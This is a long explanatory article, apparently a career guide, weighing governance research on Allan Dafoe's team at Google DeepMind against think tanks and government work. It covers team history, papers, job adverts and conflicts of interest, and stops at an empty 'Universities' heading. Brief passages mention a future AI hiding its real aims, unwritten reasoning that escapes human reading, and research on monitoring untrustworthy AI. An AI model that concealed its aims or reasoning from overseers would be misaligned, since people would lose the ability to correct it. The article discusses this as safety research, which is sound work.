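# Governance and strategy research at Google DeepMind under Allan Dafoe as a career choice

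## Allan Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind and the jobs in it

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI developer. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging two research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, and it builds Gemini, the general-purpose model behind Google's AI products. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it is a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A small team there under the political scientist Allan Dafoe does governance research, the study of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that could steer the development and use of AI. The team also does strategy research, the study of how advanced AI may develop and how companies and governments should prepare, and it briefs the company's leaders on both.

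People who want to do this kind of research can also do it in think tanks, governments and universities, and they disagree about whether those are better places for it than Google DeepMind. Much of the disagreement depends on what the job at the company involves.

According to the Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Allan Dafoe*, he was a professor at Yale before 2016 and studied peace between great powers, including what causes peace among liberal states and how far reputation and honour motivate war. He later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which started inside Oxford University and is now an independent nonprofit with Dafoe on its board. In 2021 he moved to DeepMind. He had already been advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and he told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that he expected to be more useful to them from inside.

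### What the team works on

The team has had three names. It was first called Long-term Strategy and Governance, the name used in IGCC's *Allan Dafoe*, an old profile from a University of California institute that studies international conflict. By July 2024, Dafoe gave his title as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance in *Select Recorded Talks*, a page on his website. In March 2026, the team was hiring under the name Frontier Strategy and Governance, in Google DeepMind's job posting *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance* (2026). "Frontier" here refers to large general-purpose models such as Gemini.

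Dafoe described the work to 80,000 Hours in February 2025, when the team was using the middle one of its names. He said the team was "quite small", without giving a number, and leaned heavily on partner teams. It worked on frontier safety, frontier governance and frontier planning.

Frontier safety staff try to find out what dangerous abilities are emerging in new models, forecast when others will arrive, and plan how to manage the risk. Their main tool is the dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as aiding cyberattacks. This work also led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published procedure for managing extreme risks from its most capable models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on such testing by Toby Shevlane, Dafoe and others, proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities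 and, separately, for a model's inclination to use them for harm. The results would then inform decisions about further training, release and security. Testing of this kind is now routine at Google DeepMind, so the paper is mainly of historical interest.

It is unclear whether Dafoe's team still helps test models for dangerous capabilities. Two groups were involved in 2024. Dafoe wrote that July that he oversaw work on dangerous capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation. The same year, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team reported that its Frontier Safety subteam was developing and running those evaluations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) The name of Dafoe's team no longer includes "safety", and none of the duties in the March 2026 advertisement involves testing models. An undated Google DeepMind advertisement,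 *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, places the people who measure risk in the AGI Safety and Alignment Team.

That could be the result of a transfer. It could equally be that the technical team had always run the tests and the new name reflects that existing division of labour. No public announcement confirms either explanation.

The second line of work, frontier governance, is advice on norms, policies, regulations and institutions, mainly to improve safety. For example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Dafoe and others, describes four bodies that states might create. A commission would build expert consensus on what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. A governance organisation would set international safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor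 compliance. The other two are a collaborative to widen access to the best AI and a joint project in which leading researchers would work on safety. This paper also reflects the time it was published, some months before the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

Dafoe said the team's frontier planning involves looking ahead for considerations that powerful AI will raise on the way to AGI, and advising Google DeepMind, Google and society at large. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a recent paper of this kind, asks how AI might continue to develop after it reaches human level. Dafoe is one of its fourteen authors, who also include Legg and several machine learning researchers, so the paper is an example of the work he takes part in but not purely a product of his team.

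ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, which the authors describe informally as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. They lay out four routes to it:

- making AGI systems larger
- finding a new technical paradigm
- combining many AI agents into collectives
- using AI to improve AI

All four are based on an estimate of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, rounded down to 10 in the estimate. Ten more years at that rate would mean ten billion times as much effective compute.

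Genewein and colleagues then drop the assumption most open to doubt, that spending keeps growing. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They therefore expect today's AI abilities to become a cheap commodity even if the best models stop improving. They acknowledge that extrapolation is a weak guide, because the uncertainty in each growth rate compounds, more advanced models may need far more computing power, and growth in finite systems usually flattens out. One of their modest practical proposals is to measure how far AI is automating AI research over time, which they think could greatly improve forecasting at little cost.

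### How the job has changed

A user named vishal posted an early hiring notice for the team on the Effective Altruism Forum. The notice is undated but names the employer as "DeepMind", so it very probably predates the April 2023 merger. DeepMind wanted several research scientists to map the risks and opportunities of AI "from a long-term global perspective" and to recommend actions, norms and institutions that would improve decisions about it. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, analytical skill, and the ability to learn complicated political, social and technical subjects fast. The notice didn't specify a minimum number of years of experience or a location, and it didn't mention briefing executives or publishing. In a comment, a leader of DeepMind's technical AGI safety work welcomed the hiring and said the two groups were building close links so that they could design governance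 and alignment mechanisms together (alignment mechanisms are ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

The post that closed on 2 April 2026 resembles a job on a policy planning staff. Four of the six duties Google DeepMind listed serve people inside the company. The researcher prepares briefings and recommendations for the leadership, looks for projects that will affect executive decisions, follows developments in AI and updates colleagues on them, and writes memos and risk analyses that internal decision makers can digest easily. The other two duties are broader, and involve proposing and leading research projects and working with people inside and outside the company. None of the six mentions publication, which matters for a candidate who mainly wants to publish papers. Publishing is clearly possible, though, since *From AGI to ASI* came out with Dafoe's name on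 it two months after the post closed.

In September 2024 Google DeepMind was looking mainly for people in early or mid-career. By 2026 it wanted mid-career and senior people, though it would still consider beginners. It asked for at least five years in governance, policy or strategy research or in a technical field such as security or hardware, and for knowledge of the technical AI landscape and the history of major government decisions on AI. The team's listed expertise included ethics and philosophy in the early notice and again in 2024. The 2026 list omits them, though it ends with "other domains", and Google DeepMind invited applications from people who know forecasting, geopolitics, international security and risk management. It strongly preferred people who could work in London, and mentioned hubs in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

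Google DeepMind posted a second advertisement under the team's name, *Researcher, Frontier Strategy and Governance, DeepMind* (2026), on 25 July 2026. It lists writing research papers as the first duty, and its other tasks include "defining the data structure" of projects. Applicants need two years of experience leading a research agenda and either a PhD in computer science or a related field or equivalent practical experience. The advertisement mentions governance only in the job title. Most of this looks like Google's stock text for research posts, so it is weak evidence that the team had turned towards publishing. Unlike the March advertisement, this one lists Washington as a possible location and states a salary.

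Google DeepMind has advertised other governance jobs with stated salaries, but none is known to be in Dafoe's team. The best paid is the *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, who leads research on the Frontier Safety Framework, models severe risks, revises the framework, manages a team of researchers and writes the company's external safety reports. The *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind* deals with standards bodies and sets up protocols under which governments test models. The *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026) works on standards and is based in London or possibly Washington.

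| Post | Date of advertisement | Salary range | In Dafoe's team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, Frontier Strategy and Governance | 25 July 2026 | $156,000–228,000, plus 15% target bonus and equity | Yes, by the team's name |
| Research scientist, Frontier Safety Framework | Undated | $207,000–300,000, plus 20% target bonus and equity | Not known |
| Governance manager | Undated | $188,000–205,000, plus 15% target bonus | Not known |
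| Senior standards and governance manager | 4 July 2026 | $228,000–248,000, plus equity | Not known |

These figures are all in dollars, and the first three are explicitly for US staff. They are a poor guide to what the team pays in London, where it has preferred to hire.

### Neighbouring groups

Outsiders easily confuse Dafoe's team with several others, and an applicant may well be better suited to one of those. Dafoe's team overlaps most with the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Google DeepMind describes as its primary team for technical approaches to severe harms from AI. Besides measuring risk, that team studies how people can supervise systems that outperform them and how to read a model's inner workings (mechanistic interpretability). It had between 30 and 50 people in 2024, depending on who was counted as a member. Its risk assessment job requires extensive research experience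 with deep learning and strong Python, which few political scientists have.

Staff under Owen Larter handle policy and public affairs, which means representing the company's positions to governments and the public. Larter's title was Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs when he discussed the company's partnerships with national governments and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier and Larter, 2026). Dafoe's team, which researches what rules AI needs, works with the policy staff, and the two groups may share a boss. An undated Stanford University profile, *Tom Lue*, describes Lue as the Google DeepMind vice president who oversees legal, public policy and "frontier AI safety & governance teams". That last phrase is close to the old name of Dafoe's team, but the profile does not mention Dafoe.

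The responsibility staff are another separate group. In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that about 90 of them would leave Google DeepMind in early September for Google's global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. This description does not match the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, although the DIGITIMES headline refers to an "AI safety team". It is not clear whether anyone from Dafoe's team moved.

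The company's ethics researchers, of whom the philosopher Iason Gabriel is the best known, work on what AI systems ought to value and how they should treat people. The comment under the early hiring notice already referred to the Ethics Team as a distinct group. The separation is not strict, since Gabriel also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*.

The DeepMind Institute is mainly a place to publish. Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika introduced it as a forum for interdisciplinary thinking about AGI. Its essays cover subjects such as economic policy and whether people will still be able to read an AI's reasoning. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who lead the technical safety team, wrote the essay on AI reasoning.

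The leadership that Dafoe's team briefs has changed. On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the company and the development of Gemini. Dafoe joined Google DeepMind to advise Hassabis, who no longer runs it but still advises Kavukcuoglu and Pichai on AGI.

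## The case for doing governance research inside the company

The main argument for working inside Google DeepMind is that a few people there will make very important decisions, and someone who works alongside them can help them decide well. Dafoe made this argument when 80,000 Hours asked why he had left GovAI while it was doing well. He thought his informal advice to Hassabis and Legg could do a lot of good, but that inside the company he would understand their decisions better and could also advise many other people making important decisions there. His leaving seems to have done GovAI little harm, since Dafoe says it has produced even more good work and good people under his successor, Ben Garfinkel.

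### Advising the people who decide

Dafoe's argument depends on four claims:

1. At turning points in history, a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals.
2. The development of AGI is such a turning point, and the leaders of Google DeepMind will probably be among those individuals.
3. These leaders have the right character and competence, so it is good to make them more effective.
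4. Someone inside the company can give them better advice than someone outside it.

*AI Governance* (2020), an essay Dafoe wrote the year before he joined DeepMind, gives the best example of how much individuals can matter. In 1945 and 1946 the United States and other countries tried to put nuclear weapons under international control. Dafoe thinks the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost defeated it. Bernard Baruch, who presented a version of it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts need to be ready to adapt what they know to the negotiation at hand and to have "trusted access" to the people with power.

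The same example shows that access can do harm, because it makes an adviser more influential whether or not the advice is good. In a footnote, Dafoe adds that Groves helped convince American decision makers that the country would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time. Groves was wrong, but he could persuade them because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and the world's nuclear supplies.

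The essay also gives a reason why unpublished advice could be worth a career. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from things other than the written results, such as expertise, contacts, credibility and trained people. He expects any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead to fail, but thinks the planner learns things that will be useful when a real negotiation starts. If he is right, a job spent largely on briefings and memos can be as valuable as one spent on papers. However, his 80% includes training junior researchers and building the field, which a think tank or university can do at least as well as a company.

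Google DeepMind's leaders are influential because the company builds some of the world's most capable AI models, but how much their decisions matter depends on how AI develops. Dafoe wrote in 2020 that if one system might rapidly improve itself and overtake everything else, it makes sense to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. If AI instead spreads through the economy as electricity did, or takes the form of many different systems, the opportunities to reduce risk are more widely spread and existing institutions matter more. He saw value in all these views and wanted people to work in many places.

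The claim about character is the hardest for an outsider to check. Dafoe wants leaders who understand the stakes, care about safety and have the wisdom to make hard decisions under uncertainty. He also wants them to be competent, because well-meaning people with "clumsy hands" can still cause a disaster. He finds Hassabis and Legg extremely impressive on all these counts. He knows them far better than most people do, but he also works for their company. There is public evidence of their competence, such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that led to a Nobel Prize, but there can't be much about how wisely they would handle a decision nobody has faced before. Kavukcuoglu has run the company day to day since August 2026, so a candidate who trusts Dafoe's judgement of the two founders still needs to assess Kavukcuoglu.

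Outsiders also can't easily check whether advice from inside is better, since most of it is confidential. There is good reason to think it could be, because an adviser who can see the results of sensitive tests has an advantage. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's technical AGI safety team, told 80,000 Hours that tests of whether models can help with weapons of mass destruction produce much information that is itself hazardous, and that many outside evaluators probably lack Google's information security. But Dafoe already had the founders' trust when he joined, whereas a new researcher on his team would not, and would at first reach the leadership mostly through briefings and through Dafoe.

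### If competition decides, what can an adviser change?

Dafoe's earlier academic work makes it less obvious that advisers matter. He concluded that military and economic competition limits how far people can control technological change. A society can refuse a useful technology for a while, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the society must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to the rival.

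His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, whose choice to give up guns lasted only as long as stronger countries left Japan alone. In the account Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours, the government brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted about 200 years, until Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States in 1853 with steamships and cannon to force Japan to open up to trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

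Other scholars give the thesis some support. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. In their account, competition makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed up adoption, so leaders still choose, but under pressure. The essay *No True Scotland* offers some evidence against the thesis, collecting cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths. It argues that more paths are workable than people tend to assume, though it acknowledges doubts about whether such cases tell us much about modern technology.

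If Google DeepMind adopted an expensive safeguard and its rivals did not, Dafoe's thesis suggests that the company would fall behind until it dropped the safeguard or stopped mattering, however good its advisers were. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, didn't put this objection to him directly. But when they discussed whether anyone can steer technology, Dafoe said that people should work where their effort will have a lasting effect and avoid places where the system would fully counteract it, and he gave several possible examples of where effort might last.

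Some safety work won't get done in time if it is left to the market. Companies already have a strong reason to make models follow instructions, because models that don't are bad products. Researchers worried about AGI helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, but Dafoe suggests it might have arrived about two years later without them. He sees more value in working on problems that companies don't have to solve for today's products, such as a future system that hides its real aims. He compares this to inventing the seatbelt before the car. He admits that it is hard to do on purpose, since someone has to spot two workable directions and predict where each will lead.

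Early choices can also last. Once a company has put money and expertise into one approach, changing course is expensive, so Dafoe recommends asking about the consequences at the start of a large investment, though he also thinks people often exaggerate how much early choices matter. In its review of AI governance in 2020, GovAI similarly described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create institutions that last.

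Coordination is the answer that best fits Dafoe's thesis, because it changes the competition itself. If every leading company has to adopt a safeguard, none of them falls behind by doing so. Dafoe calls global coordination almost necessary and sufficient for a good outcome. He hopes companies will converge on a common safety standard instead of each keeping its own framework. His team helped set up a fund for safety research through the Frontier Model Forum, where the companies work together. But a company can only do part of this. Dafoe thinks governments usually have to address dangers created by the structure of a situation, such as the pressures that led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which is a reason to advise governments as well as companies.

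Dafoe's thesis is also about the long run. He observes that scholars tend to find choice when they study individual decisions and constraint when they study centuries, and he thinks both can be right. So a company might have some freedom for a time, even if competition eventually removes it. That time could be short, since he expects the cost of training a model of given ability to keep falling about tenfold every two years, but he considers two years a long time in AI. In the outcome he considers hopeful, responsible developers keep the best models and use them to defend against misuse of weaker ones.

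That hope depends on the responsible developers staying ahead, so an adviser who shares it has a reason to help Google DeepMind compete as well as to make it more careful. The argument also depends on the judgement that Google DeepMind is one of the responsible developers.

### Making safety measures fit

Shah's argument for working inside is more practical. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once. It must follow instructions, answer quickly, speak several languages and be safe, all with a single set of weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

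For this reason, Shah thinks people worried about AI should treat the company as apathetic rather than hostile. He calls this a simplification. He believes the company does care, and notes that DeepMind has long paid for an AGI safety team it didn't need to have. But everyone is busy, so a proposal is most likely to succeed if it spells out exactly what to change and why the change won't harm anything else.

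People inside the company are better placed to put safety ideas into practice. For example, adding a safety dataset to a model's later training sometimes makes the model worse at something unrelated, which an outsider would struggle to predict. Shah says his team has plenty of ideas and now needs more people to implement the obvious ones. In a summary of the 4 December 2025 interview, Wiblin quotes him calling company safety teams "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level".

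*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a frontier AI company's safety team, makes the related point that an outsider's idea affects a company's models only if someone there reads it, finds it convincing and uses it. Inside the company, persuading the right people is part of a manager's job. This advantage matters more if AGI is close, because outside ideas then have less time to spread. The post also warns that changing a whole company's views is probably far harder than new staff expect. Outside ideas do sometimes influence companies. Shah's example of the most useful external research is work by the nonprofit Redwood Research on how to monitor and restrain AI systems that might be untrustworthy.

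Shah's team can only advise. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he can go to Anca Dragan, who can recommend against launching it, but Pichai makes the final decision. Shah considers this healthy and sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. His approach, like Dafoe's, works only if the leaders listen.

Shah was talking about technical work, and only some of his argument applies to governance. Inside knowledge clearly helps with writing rules that a company can follow. For instance, many people want companies to test for dangerous capabilities before every release. Shah thinks this encourages companies to make the tests quick, because launch schedules are tight. He would rather test at regular intervals and set the danger threshold low enough to leave a safety margin between tests. Whether or not he is right, a governance researcher who has never seen a launch schedule could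 easily miss the problem.

But many governance measures are supposed to constrain the company. An outside audit or a delayed release may harm the company's other goals. When a measure does, the company may have a reason to resist it, and the apathetic model becomes less useful.

Shah gives strong reasons to do governance research but weaker ones to do it at Google DeepMind, because his hopes for governance lie mostly outside the company. He favours auditors who have enough access to understand the details but don't share the biases of company staff, and he prefers industry standards to action by one company. He also expects governance to fall behind technical safety. AI that speeds up AI research should also speed up technical safety research, since the work is similar, but governance needs different skills, and much of society may be unwilling to use AI for it. If he had to change careers,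 his top two choices would be finding ways to speed up governance and working on scorecards that rate companies on safety.

Being close to technical researchers is a better reason to work inside the company. The technical safety leader who commented on the hiring notice from vishal wanted close links between the two groups because strategy and governance questions are "coupled to technical safety". Shah's interview includes an example of what that could mean. Today's models do much of their hard reasoning in text that people can read, and his team has found a way to calculate how much step-by-step reasoning a given design can do without writing anything down. Wiblin suggested that the company could limit this unwritten reasoning. Shah thought that would work, and that an industry standard would be even better. Writing such a standard takes people who understand the measure and people who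 know what governments and rival companies would accept. Once the method is public, though, outsiders can work on the standard too.

Google's reputation could make work inside the company more influential. When recruiting, the technical safety team says that Google is known for being serious and responsible, so its actions generally affect policy more than the same actions by other companies. The team gives no examples. Shah, who stresses that he is speaking for himself, offers one possible reason in the interview excerpt in *rohin shah on agi safety*. He says Google is "paranoid" about commitments, which makes its statements easier for him to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. Critics called the first Frontier Safety Framework weak because it never used the word "commit", but Shah thinks it gave a more accurate picture of what Google would do. This caution is also a drawback for a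 governance researcher, because a company that is slow to make promises will also be slow to adopt an ambitious proposal.

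## The case for a think tank, government or university instead

Many people who argue against working at a frontier AI company agree with Dafoe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. They doubt that someone on a company's payroll can propose fair rules for it or keep a clear view of the danger, and some think the job does harm even when the researcher does it well. Most of them discuss technical jobs or AI companies in general, so their arguments need some adjusting to apply to a small team of advisers.

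### Writing rules for one's own employer

A company that helps design AI policy is helping to write rules for itself and its competitors. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review by 80,000 Hours, warns readers about this conflict of interest in a footnote. 80,000 Hours still thinks governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, and credits them with contributing to the US executive order on safe AI.

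The conflict of interest can matter even when everyone is honest. Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind is comparing two safety rules, one that requires a lot of expensive testing and one that limits how often a company may release new models. Google can afford the tests more easily than a start-up can, and the researcher's colleagues will have sound practical reasons for disliking the limit. The researcher might sincerely recommend the testing rule, which would also suit Google.

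Dafoe's team has a serious conflict of interest when its research reaches governments, through its publications or the policy staff. The conflict matters less when the team's work serves people inside the company, which has to make its own decisions anyway, and most of the duties in the March 2026 job advertisement are of that kind.

The main defence is that people who have never worked at a company may propose rules that don't work there, as Shah's example of rushed pre-release tests suggests. Readers can also see who employs an author and discount the argument accordingly. The company's name can even be useful, according to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI strategy. He argued in a comment on Elmore's *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) that a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have had much less effect on public debate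 if an unaffiliated group had written it. But readers can only discount an argument properly if they can check it. They can't check confidential evidence, and access to such evidence is one of the main advantages of working inside.

### Belief drift

Belief drift happens when colleagues, pay or status change someone's views without good arguments. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. Eleven replied, and two warned about belief drift.

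One person had noticed that people at AI companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity explain much of this. The other described how it could happen. Someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, comes to admire the systems they build, and ends up saying that AI risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them when they joined.

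Neither of them advised against working at AI companies. The first considered the companies a great place to learn early in a career, and liked the idea of alignment researchers spending some of their time inside them and some outside. The second favoured taking such a job to gain skills, but only for those who stay friends with people who worry about AI and keep reading about the risks.

This evidence consists of impressions, and it can't show whether working at an AI company changes people's views, because people who expect alignment to be easy are probably more willing to join one.

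Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, is far more certain that drift will happen. A commenter called Jason took no position on whether people should accept these jobs, but hypothesised from the post that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. He suspects that almost everyone thinks they are a net influencer, which can't be true if the influence people give and receive has to balance. A new researcher in a large company seems more likely to be influenced by others than to influence them, though the balance alone doesn't show this.

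80,000 Hours is less worried, because it thinks the leading companies care enough about the risks that a complete reversal of someone's views is unlikely. It points out that colleagues may also have good arguments. Still, drift may do more damage in governance research than in engineering, where testing the model may expose a mistaken belief that a safety measure works. A researcher who gradually comes to think that a delay is unnecessary may never get such a correction.

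### Helping a company that speeds up AI

80,000 Hours considers speeding up AI development the main reason not to work at a frontier AI company. These companies are trying to build highly capable general AI, and competition pushes them to do it quickly. Most jobs there, including those in sales and fundraising, help them build it sooner, which leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests avoiding work whose main effects include speeding up this development, though it allows exceptions.

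Dafoe's team doesn't train models, so it probably does little to speed up the company directly. A more relevant worry is that a respected team studying the dangers of AI makes its employer look careful, which can reassure governments and attract researchers who might otherwise stay away. Most of the company's effort still goes into making AI more capable. The harshest version of this view is that most safety work at these companies mainly provides an excuse for building ever larger models. If that is right, Google's reputation for responsibility, which its technical safety team offers as a reason to join, makes matters worse.

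Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, took a less absolute view in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on the updated *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). He thinks people should ask how much a piece of work advances safety relative to capabilities, because nearly all useful safety work also makes models more useful. Another commenter quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds it indefensible for people worried about extinction to build frontier models to gain experience or influence. But Mowshowitz accepts safety jobs at companies that do legitimate safety work, provided the work doesn't end up improving capabilities, and governance research would usually meet that condition.

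80,000 Hours also gives reasons why a company's success might reduce risk. A careful company can set an example for others. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of 2023 seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents the following year, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A careful company that stays ahead might also prevent a reckless one from setting the pace. Slowing down now could make later progress more sudden, because computing power would keep accumulating.

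80,000 Hours is unconvinced by applicants who reason that someone else will do the same work if they turn the job down. A company usually makes an offer to the person it expects to do the job best, so hiring the next candidate would make some difference. If the work is harmful, a person who does it better will do more harm.

### Can one new employee make a difference?

Another objection is that nobody joining now could slow a frontier AI company down. A new employee would have to gain influence in an organisation committed to rapid progress without coming to share its outlook, then push against its financial interests and survive the backlash. Many safety-minded people at OpenAI have already left. Elmore thought in 2016 that it was worth placing such people there, but believes the chance had gone by the time ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was. She now expects that almost nothing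 would change at the companies if all the staff who share her concerns resigned. She thinks these jobs, and even the hope of getting one, do harm by stopping people from speaking publicly about the danger.

One person could do a lot of good at a company without turning it around. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the companies will build superintelligence that is safely aligned. Someone who raised that to 20.01% would have achieved an enormous amount, given what is at stake. But if the job also sped up the company enough to lower the world's chances by a hundredth of a percentage point in some other way, the gain would disappear. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the example doesn't establish whether a particular job's influence would be good.

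Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks much of the disagreement comes from how likely people think catastrophe is, as he discussed in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People who think that catastrophe is very likely and that alignment research is hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only solution, and a company job doesn't help bring one about. People who think AI can't be stopped but will probably turn out all right are keener to improve the odds from inside a company.

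Todd sees some value in a few worried people working even at a reckless company, because the first few improvements may be easy and someone could raise the alarm. But he thinks most people can't keep this up, and that those who disagree with a company's mission tend to leave within a couple of years. So someone who considers Google DeepMind reckless would probably be a poor fit for Dafoe's team, even if they agreed with its research aims.

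### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours published its review in June 2023 and substantially updated it in August 2024 because intervening events had made the organisation more concerned about frontier AI companies. The review drew on *Anonymous advice* and two later surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers experts. Its verdict is "it's complicated", because such a job may be the best way for some readers to help, while other jobs at the same companies could be extremely harmful.

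It recommends technical safety research, information security, designing company policies for releasing models safely, and some governance research and advocacy. It advises against most other jobs unless the reader has great confidence in the company's leadership.

80,000 Hours also says that the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. This is in tension with Dafoe's argument for working inside a company, which is based entirely on influence. The advice makes most sense for an engineer who hopes to raise ethical concerns alongside other work. Dafoe's team exists to advise, so its members at least have an official way to reach decision-makers.

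For people who do join, most of the advice is about staying independent:

- Spend time with people outside the company who work on AI risk, and keep friends whose income doesn't depend on its success.
- Be financially and psychologically ready to quit.
- Raise the most important concerns, but choose them carefully.
- Watch for changes to the job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other ones.

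It also suggests judging a company by actions that involve a sacrifice, since the staff an applicant meets will tend to believe in the company. One commenter on the forum version thought all this made self-deception too easy, because readers will assume that the warnings apply to other people. He wanted the verdict to tell people to "err on the side of not joining".

Todd still gave "it's complicated" as the short answer in May 2026, but he put more emphasis on motives. He thinks people have reason to double-check the conclusion that a well-paid job at a famous company is the most useful thing they can do, because it is so convenient. He suggests they write down in advance what would make them leave, and tell friends who are willing to challenge them. He also wants people to spread their efforts across many approaches, including preparations for a temporary pause. 80,000 Hours' newer guide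 to governance careers, *AI policy and strategy research*, says that research roles at AI companies may offer real influence over how those companies handle risk, and refers readers to the organisation's older review for the drawbacks.

### Think tanks

Think tanks and research nonprofits are the closest alternative to Dafoe's team because they do similar research. They can publish it under their own names, and they can criticise a frontier AI company without asking its permission. 80,000 Hours recommends GovAI, the policy research organisation RAND, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), among others.

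CSET shows what this work can achieve. When its researchers began studying export controls, data protection and cybersecurity for AI in 2019, few policymakers were interested. Once AI advanced and the government needed expertise, they could provide it. They testified to Congress on hardware export controls, and CSET's founding director became an adviser to the president.

80,000 Hours chose CSET as a success story, and most think tank work has less effect. *The US AI policy landscape*, another 80,000 Hours guide, calls the impact of think tanks "lumpy" because they are far from decision-makers. It quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, who thought most think tanks would "fail most of the time" if judged by whether governments adopt their policies. The best think tanks compensate by earning officials' trust, so they can get a proposal to the right person at the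 right time.

Several experts also warned 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may prove useless. Even when a policy passes, it is usually hard to tell whether a particular study made any difference. The same is true of a memo inside a company, although its author may at least hear what the executives decided. Outsiders also lack access to the unreleased models and confidential test results that a company researcher might see.

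### Government

Government researchers can have official authority, which companies and think tanks lack. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that putting a policy into practice is often harder than thinking of it, and that even fairly junior staff can matter because decision makers rely on experts. Mistakes in government also matter more, because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided report or company practice.

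80,000 Hours names the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as top options, with both research and governance roles, although they can't match company pay. Most US federal jobs require American citizenship, and some also require a security clearance, which can take many months. Many political posts are open only to supporters of the party in power.

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates American and foreign models and develops methods for testing them, but it was unstable in 2026. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In July, its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November, it still had no permanent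 leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, an arrangement that raised concerns about its independence.

For now, someone who wants to publish may have more freedom at Google DeepMind than at CAISI. This doesn't apply to the UK institute, the more natural alternative for applicants in London, where Dafoe's team prefers to hire. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead governance work at OpenAI.

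American state governments are another possibility. *The US AI policy landscape* describes them as faster than Congress and short of technical expertise, so one capable person can make a large difference. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks, though Congress could still override such laws.

### Universities

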